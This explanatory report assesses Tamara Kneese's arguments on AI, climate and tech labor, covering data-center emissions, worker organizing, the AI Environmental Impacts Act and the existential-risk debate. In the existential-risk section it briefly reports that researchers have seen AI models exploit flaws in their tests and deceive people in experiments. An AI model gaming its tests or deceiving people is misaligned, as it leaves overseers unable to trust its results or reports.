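It is unclear whether the grant ran its full term. The two-year award dates from 2024, so it would have ended around the second half of 2026. During that period, the government canceled many research grants. The American Institute of Physics reported that the cuts had reached every NSF directorate, including the one for technology and innovation that helped run this program. There is no evidence that Kneese's award was canceled, and in May 2026 her Data & Society profile still listed her as the grant's principal investigator. It is also unclear whether the team ever applied for the larger grant.

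### Partnership on AI and Virginia

On December 11, 2025, Kneese discussed *Turning the Tide* with Eliza Pan of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. Data & Society (2025) still introduced her as director of the climate program. By May 2026 she had left for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Neither she nor Data & Society is known to have given a public reason for the move.

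The available biographies give only her title at Partnership on AI, so her work there is just as unclear. She is still an affiliate of Data & Society, and affiliates may take part in funded projects, so she didn't have to drop her earlier research.

Data & Society's climate program still existed in June 2026. Its *Climate, Technology, and Justice* page was online and described its research in the present tense, but it is unclear whether anyone had replaced Kneese. At least one other researcher has left. Hannah Lipstein, who studied the environmental effects of the AI supply chain there, now works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Lipstein*. The two departures may have left the program with less capacity for new fieldwork.

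The UVA Environmental Institute announced Kneese's fellowship in August 2026. She was to continue working with Hicks and Reia, and also with Lauren Bridges, a UVA media scholar who has a grant to study how data center growth affects power, water and community well-being. They planned workshops with community organizations, policymakers and technologists around Charlottesville, and case studies of how towns with data centers have negotiated with technology companies and local governments. The case studies would form the basis of a guide for other communities.

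Kneese said the team would develop the framework for assessing AI's effects during the fellowship, so the planning grant had apparently not produced a finished one. The guide may be more likely to change decisions than the San José assessment was. Data centers generally need local permits, so a town can sometimes refuse a data center or set conditions on it, whereas the residents in San José could only advise. But the guide would be less useful where officials have already approved the project or want the tax revenue more than their residents want to stop the building. No available source confirms that the fellowship began in September as planned.

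## What does Kneese argue about AI, climate and labor, and how well does it hold up?

The planned guide to negotiating over data centers fits an argument Kneese has made since 2023. She thinks measuring emissions does little to cut them unless the people who measure them can also change what a company builds.

### Measuring without power

She first made this case at length in *Climate Justice & Labor Rights*, a 2023 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. These companies judge their staff by numerical targets, so staff get credit for producing a carbon figure whether or not emissions fall. Kneese questions the value of transparency if nobody has the authority to act on it. Carbon-aware scheduling, which runs computing jobs when electricity is cleanest, has this problem because a developer who knows the cleanest hour still needs a manager willing to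 wait.

Some employees who care about the climate join employee resource groups, which staff run with their company's permission and organize around a shared identity or cause. Kneese, who belonged to one at Intel, writes that these groups depend on volunteers and don't always have money or support from executives. Still, she credits climate groups at Microsoft, Amazon and Mozilla with getting their employers to make climate pledges and stick to them.

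Amazon is her main recent example. In 2019, more than 8,000 of its workers signed an open letter demanding climate action, and the company promised to reach net zero by 2040. Two founders of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, say Amazon disciplined them after a climate strike and threatened to fire them. Amazon later fired them, after the group began organizing in solidarity with low-wage workers. Kneese concludes that a company may tolerate climate activism that improves its image but sees an alliance between office and warehouse staff as a threat to profits.

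People without power can't change a product, almost by definition. The more important question is how often a carbon figure leads someone else to act, and Kneese offers individual cases rather than a count. A finance department may cut electricity use without help from activists because the measurements reveal waste. She acknowledges in a later essay that companies like energy efficiency partly because it saves them money. Her argument is stronger for changes that would cost money, such as delaying a launch or turning down a client.

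### The Lucas Plan

Her main historical example is a plan written by manufacturing workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of fighter aircraft parts, when they faced layoffs in the 1970s. The plan was more than 200 pages long and contained 150 ideas for what they called socially useful products, including wind turbines and a battery-driven car. The company never carried it out. The workers spread their ideas through teach-ins and work with academics, and workers in other countries took up similar campaigns.

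Kneese values the plan because the workers questioned what their factory should make, not just how many people it should employ. In her July 2023 conversation with Hannabach, she connected the plan to the question of whether some technologies are needed at all, citing facial recognition, predictive policing and a chatbot version of Harriet Tubman.

The Lucas workers had the skills and a detailed alternative, but management still decided what to build. Their plan illustrates her point about power very well but is a weaker model for tech workers who want to win. Her other historical case, the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, had allies outside the workplace. It grew out of protests after Fairchild Semiconductor contaminated drinking water in South San Jose, and it brought together campaigns for immigrants, workers and the environment.

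### A bill to set standards

Kneese had warned against too much faith in measurement, but she soon called for more of it. "Carbon Emissions in the Tailpipe of Generative AI," which she wrote with Meg Young for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, discusses measuring, regulating and reducing those emissions. Her solo essay, *Measuring AI's Environmental Impacts Requires Empirical Research and Standards* (2024), explains what kind of measurement she wants.

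Kneese argues that measures of AI's environmental impact should cover a system's whole life, from mining and chip manufacturing to training, everyday use and disposal. Many early studies looked only at training, and she praises researchers at the AI company Hugging Face for also measuring the energy a model needs in use. Water should count too, because running a model at the hour with the lowest carbon emissions may use a lot of water. She warns that running models when the grid is clean won't necessarily lower total emissions if demand keeps growing. She also asks whether it is fair for one industry to take so much of the world's energy.

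There was no accepted standard for reporting any of this. Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Environmental Impacts Act on February 1, 2024. It would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study the energy use and pollution of AI models, hardware and data centers, including who bears the harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have convened a consortium to work out how to measure and report the effects. Data & Society's *Why We're Endorsing the AI Environmental Impacts Act* (2024) presents the bill as a way to put government resources behind a young field of research.

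The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. It would not have capped emissions, so Kneese's 2023 objection applies to it too. But public standards would have given regulators and residents some power by providing figures that companies couldn't define to suit themselves.

The case for standards has grown stronger since then. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, report that companies have become less transparent about AI's environmental impact even as they deploy it faster. *Beyond counting carbon* reports that the result of a published case changed greatly when researchers recalculated it using principles that most carbon accounting frameworks share. California's legislature passed a bill requiring data center operators to disclose more, but the governor vetoed it.

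### *Turning the Tide*

Data & Society published *Turning the Tide* on December 9, 2025. Kneese based it on 12 months of research with tech workers who care about the climate. She interviewed people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and smaller startups, and many who had quit because they thought management was hiding their company's real effects. At a Data & Society event two days later, she mentioned "many interviews" but gave no number. She had also talked to venture capitalists who specialize in sustainability, but left them out because the report was already too long.

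The report contrasts two approaches. In what Kneese calls the lab mindset, climate work in tech companies relies on measurement, efficiency and innovation. In the organizer mindset, workers use their inside knowledge and collective pressure to change what companies do. Kneese finds the lab mindset understandable. Performance reviews reward numbers, and managers need them to show shareholders, so an employee who wants to help the climate naturally starts by measuring something.

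Eliza Pan of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice described at the event how she went from the first to the second. She tried to get her part of Amazon to track carbon in its weekly and monthly reports, but her colleagues had other targets to meet and kept putting her off. The company turned a group of employees who had been meeting to discuss the climate into a program of "sustainability ambassadors," who taught their teams to sort trash. Pan and others then turned to open letters, the press and a walkout, which she credits with winning the 2019 pledge.

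But Pan also said that Amazon was going backwards on the pledge. She still finds the pledge useful, because colleagues who would never join a protest may agree that the company should do what it promised. They need emissions figures to check whether it is, and Amazon didn't report a carbon footprint at the time of the group's first campaign. The two mindsets depend on each other more than Kneese's contrast suggests.

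Asked for recommendations, Kneese first suggested collecting "counter data," meaning evidence from people who live near a data center. Company figures on water and energy leave out noise and bad air, so she wants tech workers to talk to the neighbors. She mentioned asthma, cancer and miscarriages among their health problems. Researchers can use this testimony to decide where to look, but they would need health records and pollution measurements to find out whether a data center caused a particular illness. Kneese also recommended building coalitions across borders, because a company that meets resistance in the United States may build in Mexico, Chile or Argentina instead.

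Interviews are a good way to learn how a manager blocks a project or why an engineer gives up. They can't measure emissions or show how common such experiences are, especially if disillusioned people are more eager to talk. They also can't determine whether an hour spent organizing does more for the climate than an hour spent making code efficient.

Kneese did many of the interviews before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. These early interviews can support her argument that companies had begun to turn against their workers' demands even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they can't show how employees acted once their companies had aligned themselves with the new administration. Pan's account covers some of that later period. By December 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed a new letter against the company's rush into AI, although Pan said the company had made it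 harder for them to reach one another at work.

### Is climate AI's real existential risk?

Existential risk from AI usually means the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Kneese thinks the public debate about it is a distraction. In her 2024 essay, she writes that "AI's contributions to climate change are its real existential risk." In its endorsement, Data & Society likewise accuses "longtermists," who give great weight to the far future, of caring more about speculation than about people already living with a warmer climate.

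Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, disagrees. After leaving Google in 2023, he told Reuters that the threat from AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He also called climate change a huge risk, but thought it was the easier problem because people know they need to stop burning carbon, while nobody had a comparable answer for AI.

In the AI Now report, Kneese replies that arguments like Hinton's can draw money, press coverage and regulators' attention from the climate to AI. She later adds that climate change is happening now, and that because it hits the Global South hardest, many people elsewhere can easily dismiss it. A more direct answer to Hinton would be that governments have known the remedy for decades and still haven't applied it, so a problem that is technically easy may still be very hard politically.

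Her point about attention needs evidence that concern about one danger reduces action on the other, and she offers none. The endorsement similarly says that even present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, had drawn attention away from AI's supply chain. By that reasoning, campaigns against biased software would also distract from climate change.

Governments can deal with both. The same law could require a company to report its electricity use and to let outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. Jonathan Colmer, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes roughly this view in *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity* (Reia, Forelle and Wang, 2025), a collection that also includes an essay by Kneese. He wants prices to reflect environmental costs in every industry. He also lists bias, privacy violations, concentrated market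 power and AI that acts against human interests among the problems that need regulation.

Speculative and present dangers are also harder to separate than Kneese suggests. Researchers have documented AI models that exploit flaws in their tests, and models that deceive people in experiments designed to encourage deception.

In 2023, Kneese told Hannabach that she preferred to work on "actual harms in the real world," which she distinguished from existential risk. But researchers can already observe some of the behavior that makes them worry about existential risk, although it doesn't prove that AI could wipe out humanity.

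### How much does AI add to climate change?

Data centers are using much more electricity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted in April 2025 that their consumption would more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. That is slightly more than Japan uses, though AI accounts for only part of it. Goldman Sachs expected fossil fuels to meet about 60% of the growth in demand, adding about 220 million tons to global carbon emissions, according to MIT. In the United States, data centers emitted 105 million metric tons in the year to August 2024, three times the 2018 level, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further*.

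An extra 220 million tons would be roughly 0.6% of the world's yearly energy-related carbon dioxide emissions of about 38 billion tons. That is still worth preventing, since many industries could excuse themselves by pointing to a small share. But if climate change threatens civilization, nearly all of the threat comes from other sources. Kneese's phrase works as a call to set different priorities, but it greatly overstates AI's contribution.

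The footprint of a single query looks smaller still. In 2023 she repeated an estimate that adding language models to search engines could raise the emissions of each search up to fivefold. Two years later, Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold fall in one year. At that rate, ten billion prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or a thousandth of the IEA's figure for 2030. However, the median excludes training and doesn't show how much energy the heaviest uses take. Ebert and colleagues find that AI web search and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have much higher cumulative impacts than earlier systems.

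Colmer and Kneese disagree most about efficiency. Colmer points out that data centers' share of the world's electricity stayed at around 1 to 1.5% while internet traffic grew 25-fold, and that modern AI chips need 99% less power than a 2008 model for the same calculations. Kneese worries that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, and *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies it to AI.

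Recent events support Kneese on this point. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, says in Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* that by the end of 2020, data centers had begun to grow faster than efficiency improved. Since then, AI has become much cheaper to run, but companies have kept building data centers.

AI may also help to cut emissions. In a white paper for businesses, Wynne cites an IEA analysis that estimates potential savings of 1,400 million tons by 2035, compared with 300 to 500 million tons emitted by data centers. The savings depend on other industries adopting AI for that purpose, while the data centers are already running. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) checked claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited nothing. It found no case in which consumer tools like ChatGPT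 had produced large, verifiable cuts. The case for older and narrower kinds of machine learning, such as image classification, is stronger, and they aren't driving the boom in data center construction.

Oil and gas companies use AI as well. Two of Kneese's interviewees, Will and Holly Alpine, objected that a company can make its models more efficient while selling AI that helps its customers drill. Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted* explains why AI's help to drilling may outweigh its help to renewables. Fossil fuels still supply far more energy, so a small productivity gain there has a large effect, and AI can't remove the permit delays that hold up wind and solar projects.

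Kneese is therefore right that AI won't solve climate change by itself, but it could still bring a net benefit under strict climate policy. MIT Sloan (2026) argues for a carbon price and honest disclosure, and adds that any later benefits won't undo the extra warming from today's emissions.

Kneese's most durable argument is that AI causes local harm, whatever its share of global emissions. In her essay for Reia and colleagues, she lists what energy and water figures leave out, including noise, asthma, lost farmland and higher utility bills. Even electricity use that is tiny on a world scale can be a heavy load in one place. Anne Pasek, who studies the industry's energy use, writes in the same collection that data centers in Ireland are on track to account for a third of demand on the national grid.

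### Does AI make workers more productive?

At the December 2025 event, Kneese spoke of an "AI con" and suggested that workers document where AI tools fail to save time. Pan said the tools weren't yet good enough to replace people, so Amazon's shrinking teams were working 12-hour days and weekends to compensate.

Both judged the tools of 2025, and AI coding tools have been improving so quickly that such judgments soon go out of date. Pan's account also comes from a single company. The long hours there suggest that Amazon cut jobs faster than the tools could take over the work, but the tools could still save time.

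Kneese's fears for tech workers could come true even if the tools work. She said at the event that companies wanted to replace well-paid programmers and make the rest feel insecure, and effective tools would make this easier. They would also weaken the organizer mindset, since a walkout by programmers threatens a company less when it needs fewer of them.
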